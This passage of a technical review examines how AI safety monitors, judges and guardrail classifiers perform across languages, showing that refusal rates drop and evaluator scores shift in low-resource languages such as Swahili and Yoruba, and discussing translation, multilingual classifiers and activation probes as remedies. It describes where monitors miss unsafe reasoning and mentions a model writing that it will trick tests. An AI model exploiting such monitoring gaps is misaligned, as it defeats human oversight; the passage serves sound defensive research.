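That conclusion goes too far, because a model can refuse without first apologising. When a user asked in Swahili for help opening a fake bank account, Llama replied that it was unable to open bank accounts. A native speaker considered this reply safe, although it doesn't begin with an apology. The average probability for Swahili was about 0.2%, even though the native speakers found Llama comparatively good at refusing in that language. The paper also gives no separate figure for English to compare with the 1%.

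Adjusting for phrase length changes which language looks safest. Amharic had the lowest probability of a refusal phrase, but the highest average probability per token. This may be because the models split Amharic into many short tokens, and the later ones are easy to predict from the earlier ones.

The native speakers' review of full responses is more informative, though it doesn't give rates. The reviewers found repetition, corrupted Amharic script and sudden changes of language. Qwen2.5 answered a Twi question in French, apologising and guessing that the question was in Wolof. Oppong and colleagues argue that the models often understood a harmful request but failed to refuse it, and they present a Swahili response from Mistral as a clear case. But the native speaker who reviewed that response described Mistral's understanding of the prompt as limited. Oppong and colleagues' measurements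 of the models' internal activity are separate evidence.

Tests that grade full responses also find a large drop in refusals, but not a total one. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba. In the low-resource group, Qwen refused 28.8% and Llama 32.5%. The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in these languages, so they weren't refusing at random.

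Oppong and colleagues' results conflict less with the Grok findings than they seem to. Swahili is the only low-resource language in both studies. Zhang, Patel and colleagues tested commercial models and graded whole responses, with English results for comparison. Oppong and colleagues tested small open models, which they say have no explicit safety training in African languages, and measured only the probability of certain phrases. So a commercial model can be safer in Swahili than in English while a small open model rarely refuses in Swahili.

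Even among small models, the amount of text online in a language does not reliably predict how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, although Turkish has more text online than Bengali. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 61.5% in Yoruba and 92.0% in Tajik.

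Garbled text can make a model look either safe or unsafe, depending on the measure. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model without safety training scored well on safety in Hausa because it couldn't write fluent Hausa. The phrase-based measure would rate the same garbled text unsafe because it contains no apology. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak test for African languages, avoids this problem by counting refusals, harmful answers, and irrelevant or incoherent output separately.

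### Why a refusal rate is not a detection rate

Refusal rates determine how many unsafe responses a monitor has to deal with, but not what share of them it catches. Suppose users send 1,000 harmful requests in high-resource languages and another 1,000 in low-resource ones. At the average refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues found, the models would fail to refuse 121 of the high-resource requests and 561 of the low-resource ones. If all of those responses are harmful and a monitor catches 90% in each group, it misses about 12 in the first group and 56 in the second.

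A model that is safer in another language than in English can still have more undetected failures in that language if the monitor catches a smaller share of them. The reasoning versions of Grok would produce 100 unsafe responses to 1,000 English prompts and 68 to 1,000 Bengali ones. If the monitor caught 90% of the unsafe responses in English but only 70% in Bengali, it would miss 10 in English and about 20 in Bengali.

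The judges in these studies do much the same job as a monitor that reads responses, and their mistakes can look like changes in the model. Zhang, Patel and colleagues had three judge models grade the same 9,450 responses. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.78 in English, 0.72 in Swahili and 0.66 in Javanese, the lowest of the ten languages.

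## How a monitor's scores change with the language it reads

To separate a judge's mistakes from changes in the model, researchers can give the judge the same response in several languages. If the translations are good and the score still changes, the cause is the judge's handling of the language.

In one such test, evaluators tended to score the same text higher in languages with less text available. A monitor with this tendency would let more harmful text through in those languages, even if it could still tell better responses from worse ones.

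### The same responses in 23 languages

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) uses RewardBench, a set of English prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and professional translations of it into 22 languages. Eight evaluators scored the worse response to each prompt, because scores for the better ones cluster at the top of the scale.

Four of the evaluators were language models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, which rated each response from 1 to 5 following instructions written in the response's language. The other four were reward models, which developers use to train other models and which output a single number for a response's quality. A higher score means a better response, so a filter built on these evaluators accepts whatever scores above its threshold, whereas a monitor using the suspicion scores described earlier flags it.

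The language models' average rating was 3.25 in English, 3.71 in Hindi and 3.20 in Italian, the lowest. The reward models gave English the lowest average, −0.54 on a standardised scale, and Greek the highest, 0.54. Differences between languages were statistically significant for all eight evaluators.

The reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with less text online, measured by each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The Spearman correlation between that share and the average score was −0.81. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The trend was weaker for the language models.

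A language's script may explain part of the trend. Hindi, Hebrew, Greek, Arabic and Persian all scored high, and none of them uses the Latin alphabet. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet and had one of the lowest reward-model averages (−0.38, about the same as Chinese), although it has much less text online than Chinese.

The pattern was also less regular on safety prompts, which matter most for monitoring. English still scored lowest with the reward models, but with the language models it ranked in the middle, above 12 of the 22 other languages. M-Prometheus, the only one of the eight evaluators trained specifically to evaluate text in many languages, lowered several of these averages. It gave the safety responses 2.43 in English, 1.76 in Hebrew and 1.67 in Arabic, while the other three language models all rated both languages above English. A developer therefore has to measure whether each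 monitor's scores rise or fall when the language changes.

### Why ranking tests miss the shift

Developers usually check an evaluator by its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it scores the better of two responses higher. Both responses answer the same prompt in the same language. If an evaluator adds a constant b to every score in Hindi, the difference between two Hindi responses doesn't change:

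(s₁ + b) − (s₂ + b) = s₁ − s₂

Pairwise accuracy therefore stays the same however large b is, but b can change the result of a filter that compares s + b with a fixed threshold.

Suppose the scores of harmful texts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer sets the threshold so that 5% of them pass in English. The threshold is then 1.645 above their average score. If every text scores 0.5 higher in another language, the threshold is only 1.145 above the average, and the filter misses 12.6% of harmful texts instead of 5%, although it ranks them in the same order.

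The same shift reduces false alarms. If the filter rejects 5% of harmless texts in English, it rejects 1.6% in the other language. So a constant shift changes the balance between the two kinds of error without the developer choosing this, but the evaluator is no worse at distinguishing harmful texts from harmless ones.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues report mixed results for pairwise accuracy across languages, although they describe it as high and stable. On safety prompts, M-Prometheus ranked 77.6% of pairs correctly in English and 66.6% in Hebrew. On ordinary chat, the reward model URM-LLaMA fell from 97% to 56%. The researchers also counted ties as correct, which inflates the accuracy of evaluators that can give only five different ratings. Some evaluators therefore had both a shifted scale and a weaker ranking in the same language.

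### How many responses pass the same threshold

To measure the practical effect, Zhou, Resck and colleagues set one threshold at the median score across all languages and calculated each language's acceptance rate, the share of its responses that scored above the threshold. For the reward models, the highest and lowest acceptance rates differed by 43.0 percentage points on difficult chat prompts and 36.9 on safety prompts. These figures appear to be averages over the four models, so the gap can be larger for a single model.

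On safety prompts, the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Its pairwise accuracy was 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian, so a test of ranking alone would have shown little of this difference. One prompt asked why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse response agreed with that premise. That response scored −4.51 in English, below the acceptance threshold, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

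The researchers repeated the test with two newer language models. They call these models "frontier judges", though both are well behind the frontier in late 2026. On safety prompts, the gap was 19.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.7 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B reasoned before giving its rating, so reasoning evidently doesn't remove the problem. Because ratings run from 1 to 5, many responses share a score and pass or fail together, so the gap can jump when an average rating moves only slightly.

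The acceptance rates don't measure how often a filter misses harmful text, because the researchers scored the worse response of each pair, which isn't always harmful. Some of the safety prompts only sound dangerous, and the worse response to these may be an unnecessary refusal.

The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. A shift of half a standard deviation raises acceptance from 50% to 69% at one threshold, but from 5% to 12.6% at a stricter one. The second increase is smaller in percentage points, but it means that about two and a half times as many texts pass. If the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both languages, the Skywork figures correspond to a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, and a threshold that accepted 5% of the English responses would accept about 32% of the Ukrainian ones.

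The evaluators rated the general quality of responses rather than looking for signs of unsafe behaviour in reasoning traces. Scores from a monitor with detailed instructions about what to look for might vary less between languages. The study also includes no language with as few resources as Swahili or Yoruba. It classes all 23 of its languages as high- or medium-resource, with Hebrew, Greek and Ukrainian in the medium group. If the trend continued, scores for Yoruba would be even higher, but the evaluators might instead understand so little Yoruba that their scores follow no pattern.

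### Why a less familiar language might score higher

Models perform worse in languages with less text, but they may also score responses more leniently there. Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that an uncertain evaluator is more lenient because it has a less strict idea of what a good response looks like.

The researchers measured uncertainty by adding up the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gave each token in a response. A higher total means the response was less predictable to the model. For example, a response whose tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 has a total of 2.77. When results were averaged over the reward models and types of prompt, languages with higher totals tended to receive higher scores, with a correlation of 0.81. The link was much less consistent for individual models and types of prompt, where the correlation ranged from −0.66 to 0.86 and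 averaged 0.38.

This total depends heavily on how many tokens a text contains. For URM-LLaMA, the Hebrew total was 2.6 times the English one, but the average per token was nearly identical (33.97 and 33.52), so almost all of the difference came from the model splitting Hebrew into more tokens. The researchers chose the total because dividing by the number of tokens would hide the extra difficulty of a language that the model splits into small pieces. But the total mixes uncertainty with length, and a reward model might favour longer sequences.

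The values per token also look too high. A model that gave equal probability to each of 128,000 tokens, roughly the size of Llama 3.1's vocabulary, would average 11.8, so an average above 33 on ordinary text suggests a calculation mistake or an unusual unit.

Another measure supports the hypothesis better. The researchers had two of the models judge each response five times and measured how much the explanations differed in meaning. Languages with more varied explanations received higher scores, with correlations of 0.68 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.65 for Llama-3.1-70B. This measure doesn't use token probabilities, so it avoids the problem with the totals.

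Uncertainty leaves much of the shift in scores unexplained. Even after the researchers accounted for total uncertainty, knowing the language improved predictions of each reward model's score, although not significantly for URM-LLaMA on safety prompts. If uncertainty were the general cause, less predictable responses should also score higher within a single language. On difficult chat prompts, they scored significantly higher in all 23 languages with BTRM-Qwen, but significantly lower in all 23 with URM-LLaMA. On safety prompts, they scored higher in all 23 languages with URM-LLaMA and in 16 with Skywork-LLaMA, but the other two reward models mostly showed no link.

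The researchers didn't make English responses less predictable while keeping their meaning, a test that could show whether uncertainty itself raises the score. For now, a developer can't use a monitor's uncertainty to work out how far its scores have shifted.

### Why other studies found lower scores

Other research points the opposite way. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several earlier studies, judges gave lower scores to text in low-resource languages. One of these studies, *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025), had five language models judge the same answers in up to 20 languages per task and 25 overall. The tasks included answering questions, solving maths problems and summarising.

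Every answer in their test was a correct reference answer, so a perfect judge would have approved all of them. The study can therefore show how often a judge rejects good answers, which corresponds to a monitor's false alarms, but not how often a judge approves bad ones. Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested roughly the opposite case by scoring only the worse responses.

Both results would make sense if a judge distinguishes less sharply between good and bad text in an unfamiliar language, because its scores for bad responses would rise and its scores for good ones would fall. The spread of scores in the data from Zhou, Resck and colleagues fits this explanation. The reward models' scores varied most in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi, at about 4.7. However, those are scores for the worse responses only, and none of these studies compared good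 and bad responses in the same languages to see whether their scores move closer together.

The distinction matters because a developer can correct a constant shift by moving the threshold, but can't correct a loss of discrimination that way. In the earlier example, suppose that harmful texts score 0.5 higher on average, as before, but harmless texts score 0.5 lower:

| Case | Harmful texts accepted | Harmless texts rejected | Pairs ranked correctly |
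|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5% | 5% | 99.0% |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 99.0% |
| Harmful scores rise and harmless scores fall by 0.5 | 12.6% | 12.6% | 94.7% |

The last column gives pairwise accuracy on randomly chosen pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. In the third case, any threshold that lets through fewer harmful texts also rejects more harmless ones. Pairwise accuracy reflects this problem, but its fall from 99.0% to 94.7% looks minor next to error rates that have more than doubled.

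### Agreement between languages

Fu and Liu measured whether a judge gives the same verdict on an answer in every language. They used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the observed agreement P with the agreement Pₑ expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, but the results they list average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

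Low kappas like these can make disagreement look more common than it is. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14. Because it approved nearly everything, chance alone would produce 95.4% agreement between two languages, and its kappa corresponds to about 96%. On maths problems, GPT-4o approved 85% of the answers and had a higher kappa, 0.24, but its verdicts agreed for only about 80% of answers. Translating a correct answer into another language would therefore typically change GPT-4o's verdict about one time in five.

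Agreement with the English verdicts was generally highest for European languages and lower for languages such as Telugu. On the maths problems, Llama-3.3-70B's English and Telugu verdicts agreed barely more often than chance (kappa 0.002). Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya-Expanse, a model trained for many languages. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa slightly on the reading test, from 0.25 to 0.32.

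Fu and Liu recommend a majority vote among three open models when a developer doesn't know which one is most reliable. For yes-or-no verdicts, the vote was more consistent than the worst of the three models on four of the five tasks. It beat the best model on only two, so a developer who can test the models first may do better with a single well-chosen model.

Consistency also doesn't make a judge right, since a monitor could approve the same harmful plan in every language. In *When Languages Disagree* (2026), an untrained judge had its highest agreement between languages, 0.55, on difficult knowledge questions, where its accuracy was 56%. On story endings, its accuracy was 74% but its agreement was only 0.24.

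Some judges can't even rank answers reliably in the lowest-resource languages. Zhou, Luo and colleagues gave seven judges, including GPT-5.1, professionally translated knowledge questions in 15 languages and asked them to choose the better of two answers, one correct and one incorrect. Accuracy was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B did little better than guessing. Choosing between factual answers requires knowledge of the subject as well as the language, so this doesn't show that the judges would fail to recognise a harmful plan in Yoruba. But it does mean that high pairwise accuracy in Hindi or Ukrainian is weak evidence of accuracy in Yoruba.

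When the question was in English, most judges favoured an English answer over one in another language. Comparing two answers is a different task from scoring one alone, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the higher scores for less familiar languages. Monitors usually score one text at a time.

Few researchers check their judges in the languages they study. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers in a major language-technology archive that mentioned language models as judges, but only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of those relied on a single judge model, and the survey warns that researchers tend to trust judges too much in low-resource languages. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also relied on a single judge, GPT-4o, to decide which Nepali responses were unsafe in their tests. If GPT-4o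 is more lenient in Nepali than in English, the true rate of unsafe responses is higher than they reported.

### A separate threshold for each language

An obvious correction is to measure how far a monitor's scores shift in each language and move that language's threshold by the same amount. If Hindi texts score 0.5 above the average for all languages, a developer raises the Hindi threshold by 0.5, which has the same effect as subtracting 0.5 from each Hindi score.

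Zhou, Resck and colleagues tried this with their reward models. The average gap in acceptance rates between the most and least accepted languages fell from 33.4 to 11.6 points overall, and from 36.9 to 12.2 on safety prompts. They also report that the correction removed all variation in average scores, which is true by definition because subtracting each language's own deviation makes the averages equal.

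Even with equal averages, English has more very high and very low scores than Persian, so a threshold away from the middle accepts a different share of responses in each language. This explains part of the remaining gap. The evaluators also scored particular responses unusually high or low in particular languages. These differences accounted for 18.8% of the remaining variation in scores, and no single adjustment per language can remove them. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, because there were only about 100 responses per language for each type of prompt.

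The correction requires comparable texts in each language. A developer who adjusted a Swahili threshold using ordinary traffic could mistake a real difference in behaviour for a shift in the scores. If Swahili users received worse responses, for example, the average score would be lower, and the developer would lower the threshold and let more of those responses through. Separate thresholds also depend on identifying the language of each text, which is unreliable when a text mixes languages.

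### Traces are harder to judge than responses

Evaluators that read responses may not do as well with traces. The benchmark *TRACE* tested 18 guardrail models, which are classifiers trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Four open reasoning models wrote traces and responses to about 2,000 English and Chinese prompts. Two were ordinary versions, and two had been edited so that they rarely refuse. This produced 5,000 usable sets of prompt, trace and response.

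The classifiers' average F1 score was 75.8% on prompts, 70.5% on responses and 66.3% on traces. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The best classifier on traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, detected 86% of the unsafe traces and wrongly flagged 16% of the safe ones. On responses, it detected 89% and wrongly flagged 15%. The average gap between traces and responses was larger than this classifier's gap, so part of the difficulty probably comes from weaker classifiers. Developers had trained most of the classifiers on prompts and responses, which differ from traces. A trace may contain a description of a dangerous method, reasoning about whether to explain it, and a decision not to.

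The labels are less certain than human labels because three large language models voted on whether each text was safe. People reviewed a text only when none of the models in the majority had quoted a passage from it accurately. If those three models are also less accurate on traces, some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

All 18 classifiers had higher F1 scores on the traces for Chinese prompts than on those for English prompts. But F1 rises when unsafe texts are more common, so the classifiers may not be better at judging Chinese. For example, a classifier with an 80% detection rate and a 15% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 81% if 46% of the traces are unsafe and 84% if 60% are. This problem led Guan and colleagues to prefer g-mean². The comparison between traces and responses is less affected, since 46% of the traces and 45% of the responses in *TRACE* were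 unsafe.

Chinese has plenty of text, so these results can't show what happens in low-resource languages. The benchmark also includes prompts written in simple codes, which are its closest equivalent to a language the classifiers can't read. On the traces for these prompts, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 score fell from 84% to 39%. A code hides meaning much more than Swahili does, so this drop is at best an extreme case.

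The classifiers were also bad at showing which passage made a trace unsafe. Only four explained their decisions, and their explanations scored at most 15% for word overlap with the passages the labelling models had picked out. This measure is harsh, because an explanation can be right without repeating the original words. Still, a reviewer who can't read Yoruba would depend on the monitor to point to the right passage.

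### Weak monitors and missing steps

A monitor is often smaller and cheaper than the model it monitors, and it may have trouble following the reasoning even in English. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests how useful the traces of 12 open reasoning models are to weaker models. A weak model reads the beginning of a trace and tries to finish the problem, then tries again with longer portions. The main measure is the weak model's average accuracy over all portions. For example, a weak model that solves 20% of problems after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 90% after all of it scores 52.5%.

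Strong models didn't generally write the most useful traces. GPT-OSS-120B solved the most problems of the 12 models but ranked second to last on this measure. Its traces were fairly short with little repetition, and they may have skipped steps that only a strong model can fill in.

The researchers asked weak models to act as monitors and decide whether a trace had reached the right answer. Some wrong traces contained mistakes made by the models that wrote them. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the end. On maths problems, monitors flagged correct traces by mistake less often when the traces were more useful to weak models. The correlation between usefulness and precision was 0.90 for inserted mistakes and 0.87 for natural ones. After controlling for trace length, the correlations fell to 0.84 and 0.48. With only about a dozen models, 0.48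 is weak evidence.

For GPT-OSS-120B's maths traces, the monitor's F1 score was 0.83 with inserted mistakes and 0.47 with natural ones. For DeepSeek-R1, whose longer traces were more useful to weak models, the score fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. Part of this difference could come from how often each model was wrong. A more accurate model makes fewer natural mistakes, which lowers the monitor's precision and F1 even if the monitor reads the traces equally well.

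The link was weaker on logic puzzles, where more useful traces improved precision but not the detection rate. On graduate-level science questions, there was no clear link after controlling for length. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to the monitors' lack of scientific knowledge. A monitor needs some knowledge of chemistry to check a claim about a chemical reaction, whereas it can check a line of algebra from the trace alone.

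All three sets of questions were in English, and the monitors looked for wrong answers rather than unsafe behaviour. Even a monitor that is very capable in English might have the same trouble with missing steps if it reads Swahili poorly, because it would have to work out both what the Swahili says and what the model left out.

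## Translation, multilingual classifiers and activation probes as remedies

Besides adjusting the threshold, a developer whose monitor performs poorly in Swahili can translate the traces into English, use a multilingual classifier, or monitor the model's internal activations instead of its text. Most of the evidence on these three methods comes from prompts rather than reasoning traces, so it is a better guide to how well they handle a language than to how well they would catch unsafe reasoning.

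### Translating the trace

One remedy is to translate the Swahili trace into English and have the existing monitor read the translation. This helps with only one of the five conditions for a working monitor, its ability to read the text. It also depends on the translation keeping the details that make a trace suspicious. If a model writes in Swahili that it will trick the tests, and the translation says that it will adjust them, a general measure of translation quality would hardly change, but the monitor might no longer flag the trace.

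*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* measured losses of this kind in test prompts translated from English, not in traces translated into English. A reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, proposed three sets of translation instructions: one stressed structure, one intended meaning and one fluency. After a trial on 70 Thai items, the project chose a cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, with the instructions that stressed meaning.

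Another model, Gemma-3-12B, labelled 1,213 prompts as harmful or benign in English and in 11 other languages, as a check on whether harmful requests stayed harmful after translation. It received only one version of a prompt at a time. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign after translation, ranging from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian.

Much of this is probably due to Gemma's own inconsistency. It matched the original labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts, and its accuracy on the translations was at most 3.5 points lower. When given each translation beside the English, it rated 99.6% as keeping their intent or mathematical content. The true loss probably lies between these results, because a judge given the original can read missing meaning into the translation. A monitor would have only the translation, so the first test is closer to its situation.

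Translators can also refuse to translate. In the Thai trial, GPT-4o failed on 5 of the 70 items with the chosen instructions, and some of its outputs looked like refusals. A translator that refuses harmful text will fail on the traces that are most important to monitor. The developer could have the system flag any trace the translator refuses, but the system would have to recognise the refusal. Otherwise the monitor might receive "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" and attribute the refusal to the model under supervision.

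Translation also adds a delay, which matters if the monitor has to stop an action before it happens. GPT-5-mini took a median of 10.9 seconds per item and GPT-5.1 took 3.4, and a trace of thousands of tokens would take longer.

All 11 languages in that project have much more text available than Swahili. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, translated English prompts into nine languages and back with a small open translation model. They compared the results with the originals using chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters and gives identical texts 100. Spanish scored 76.6, Telugu 68.6, Swahili 61.9 and Amharic 55.5. These scores include errors from both directions, and a stronger translator would make fewer, but they suggest that translation is least accurate in the languages where monitoring most depends on it.

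### What translation cannot add

Even a perfect translation contains only what the trace contained. If only 5 of 100 Yoruba traces mention the professor whose hint led to the answer, a monitor will find the professor in only 5 of the translations.

Information theory states this limit exactly. Let B be the behaviour the monitor is looking for, T the trace, and T′ a translation made from the trace alone. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then

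I(B; T′) ≤ I(B; T)

so the translation can't reveal more about the behaviour than the trace did. A monitor may still detect much more from T′, because it can use information in English that it couldn't read in Yoruba.

Translating the trace doesn't repair bad reasoning either, as the experiments with translated Telugu maths traces suggested. It also doesn't show whether the response follows from the trace, unless the developer translates the response too. If the model already reasons in English, only the prompt and the response are worth translating. In the earlier example of an agent that misread a Telugu request to delete temporary files, translating the prompt could expose the mistake.

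### How CREST covers 100 languages

A multilingual classifier reads the original text and labels it safe or unsafe. Like translation, it addresses the monitor's ability to read the language, but it can't detect what the text omits.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) aimed to build a classifier that covers 100 languages with safety training in only 13. It builds on XLM-R, an open model already trained on unlabelled text in those 100 languages. They translated a set of harmful prompts into every language and ran them through XLM-R, which represents each sentence as a list of numbers. They then averaged the lists for each language into a single point and used a clustering algorithm to sort the points into eight groups.

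Bansal and Mishra then picked one or two languages from each group, for a total of 13 including English. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 and trained XLM-R to tell safe text from unsafe. They hoped that what the classifier learned from Hindi would also apply to Marathi, which belongs to the same group. They call all 13 languages high-resource, although one of them, Swahili, is often considered low-resource.

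Some evidence suggests that this works. A version trained only on Hindi averaged an F1 score of 83.9% in Assamese, compared with 84.7% for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi version did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi. The groups may matter less, because in six East and Southeast Asian languages, training on Chinese beat training on Hindi by less than a point, and training on both was better still.

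Bansal and Mishra tested CREST on 11 languages that were not in its safety training. These are some of the F1 scores for the larger version, which has about 0.5 billion parameters:

| Language | Average of six tests | StrongReject | JBB-Behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (in training) | 86.3 | 96.4 | 78.1 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 98.1 | 74.9 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 95.7 | 68.6 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 91.3 | 71.5 |
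| Icelandic | 82.6 | 92.3 | 74.4 |

The average across the 11 languages is 84.8%, only 1.6 points below English. But this overstates the classifier's performance, because some of the tests contain few or no harmless texts. StrongReject has only harmful prompts, so every flag is correct and a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. With perfect precision, F1 is 2r / (1 + r), where r is the detection rate. CREST's scores in the table therefore mean it detected 93% of the harmful prompts in English and 84% in Hausa.

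JBB-Behaviors has 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. If Bansal and Mishra used both halves, flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 66.7%, and CREST's 68.6% in Thai is hardly better. CREST scored only 69.8% on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, where flagging every prompt would give 61.5%. CREST seems much better at recognising dangerous topics than at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones on the same topics.

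Nearly all of these tests used machine-translated text, as the training did, so the results may not hold for text that people wrote in those languages. The larger version of CREST scored 56.8% on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of untranslated texts about local norms, while the smaller version scored 69.4%.

### A harder test in African languages

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested safety classifiers on prompts in ten African languages, including Yoruba, Swahili, Hausa and Amharic. The language model Grok 3 wrote local scenarios in English, with two safe and two unsafe prompts for each, so a classifier can't succeed just by recognising the topic. Native speakers labelled the prompts and corrected machine translations of them.

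Nearly half of the specialised safety classifiers had an average F1 of 53.1% or less in the African languages. This F1 is a weighted average across the safe and unsafe labels, so random guessing would score about 50%. A classifier can also score this low by missing most of the unsafe prompts. General-purpose language models did better than the specialised classifiers. The 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma did better than the 27-billion-parameter version.

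The classifiers that were best at recognising unsafe intent often had the largest gaps between their scores in English and in the African languages. Since Grok wrote the prompts in English, the English scores approximate how well each classifier would do with perfect translation. Translation may therefore help strong classifiers more than weak ones.

Azime and colleagues also trained their own classifiers on part of the data. These matched models up to 30 times larger, which suggests that a modest amount of checked data in the right languages can make up for a model's smaller size. CREST isn't among the classifiers named in the paper, so how it compares remains an open question.

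Neither study reports a test on reasoning traces. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly account for reasoning or context, which matter when a trace describes a dangerous method but ends in a refusal to explain it. In *TRACE*, classifiers trained on prompts and responses did worse on English and Chinese traces, so a good score on Hausa prompts may overstate how well a classifier would perform on Hausa traces.

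### Training a probe on the model's activations

An activation probe might help when a trace conflicts with the response or omits something important, because a model's activations can contain information that doesn't appear in its output.

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained probes to predict from a trace whether the response would be safe. They gave open reasoning models harmful English prompts and had the models respond after different amounts of reasoning. Automated judges labelled each response. For each partial trace, the researchers took the activations of the model's last layer at the end of the last sentence and compressed them into a list of 50 numbers, h. The probe then calculates

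P(safe) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the 50 weights in w and the constant b so that traces followed by safe responses get high probabilities. The reasoning model itself doesn't change.

These are F1 scores for predicting responses to StrongReject prompts from traces of 500 tokens:

| Monitor | Reads | s1.1-7B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
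| Linear probe | Activations | 69.1 | 56.3 | 58.0 |
| StrongReject's harmfulness classifier | Trace | 51.8 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Trace | 52.1 | 43.8 | 37.7 |
| ModernBERT, trained for the task | Trace | 43.6 | 26.3 | 43.6 |

(The identical ModernBERT scores for two different models, with identical margins of error, may be a copying mistake.)

In a smaller test with 60 examples, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and human readers. Both misjudged traces that acknowledged a request was illegal and then led to harmful instructions. The probe could also use activations after 20 sentences to predict whether the response would be safe after up to 50 more, so a developer could stop a run before the model finished.

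The F1 scores may overstate the probe's advantage over text, because F1 depends on the threshold. Chan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds. By this measure, a harmfulness classifier that read the trace paragraph by paragraph beat the probe by 61.1 to 54.2 for R1-Llama-8B and about matched it for R1-Qwen-7B. The scores measure how well each method found safe responses, so they aren't detection rates for unsafe ones.

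### Hidden states in four African languages

A probe trained on English will work in Hausa only if the model represents harmful Hausa text much like harmful English text. Oppong and colleagues tested this in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili by measuring activations at the end of each prompt.

In each language, they subtracted the average activations for safe prompts from the average for unsafe ones. The result is a direction, r, that points from safe to unsafe. They then calculated how much of the English direction the other language retains:

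retained share = 100 × (r_English · r_Hausa) / (r_English · r_English)

A value of 100% means that harmful Hausa prompts differ from safe ones as much along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. Zero means no difference along that direction, and a negative value means that harmful prompts lie on the safer side. These are the results for direct translations at layer 16:

| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
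|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |

Only Llama in Swahili retained more than 10%. Native speakers had also found Llama comparatively good at refusing in Swahili, so the two findings may be related.

These low values don't necessarily mean that the models fail to recognise harm, because the safe English prompts came from a different dataset than those in the other languages. The safe Twi prompts, for example, came from a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences, so the Twi direction reflects differences in topic and format between two collections as well as the difference between safe and unsafe prompts.

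The same problem affects the close match that Oppong and colleagues found between direct translations and localised prompts. They subtracted the same safe average from both, which makes the resulting directions more alike regardless of what the model understands.

They also trained a probe on English prompts and applied it to the harmful prompts in the other languages. The probe was nearly perfect in English but often gave low probabilities of harm in Hausa and Twi. They report its output only for harmful prompts, so it is unclear whether a lower threshold would fix the problem. That would work only if harmless Hausa prompts scored even lower.

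### Whether a probe trained on English transfers

Tests that include harmless prompts can distinguish these two cases. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

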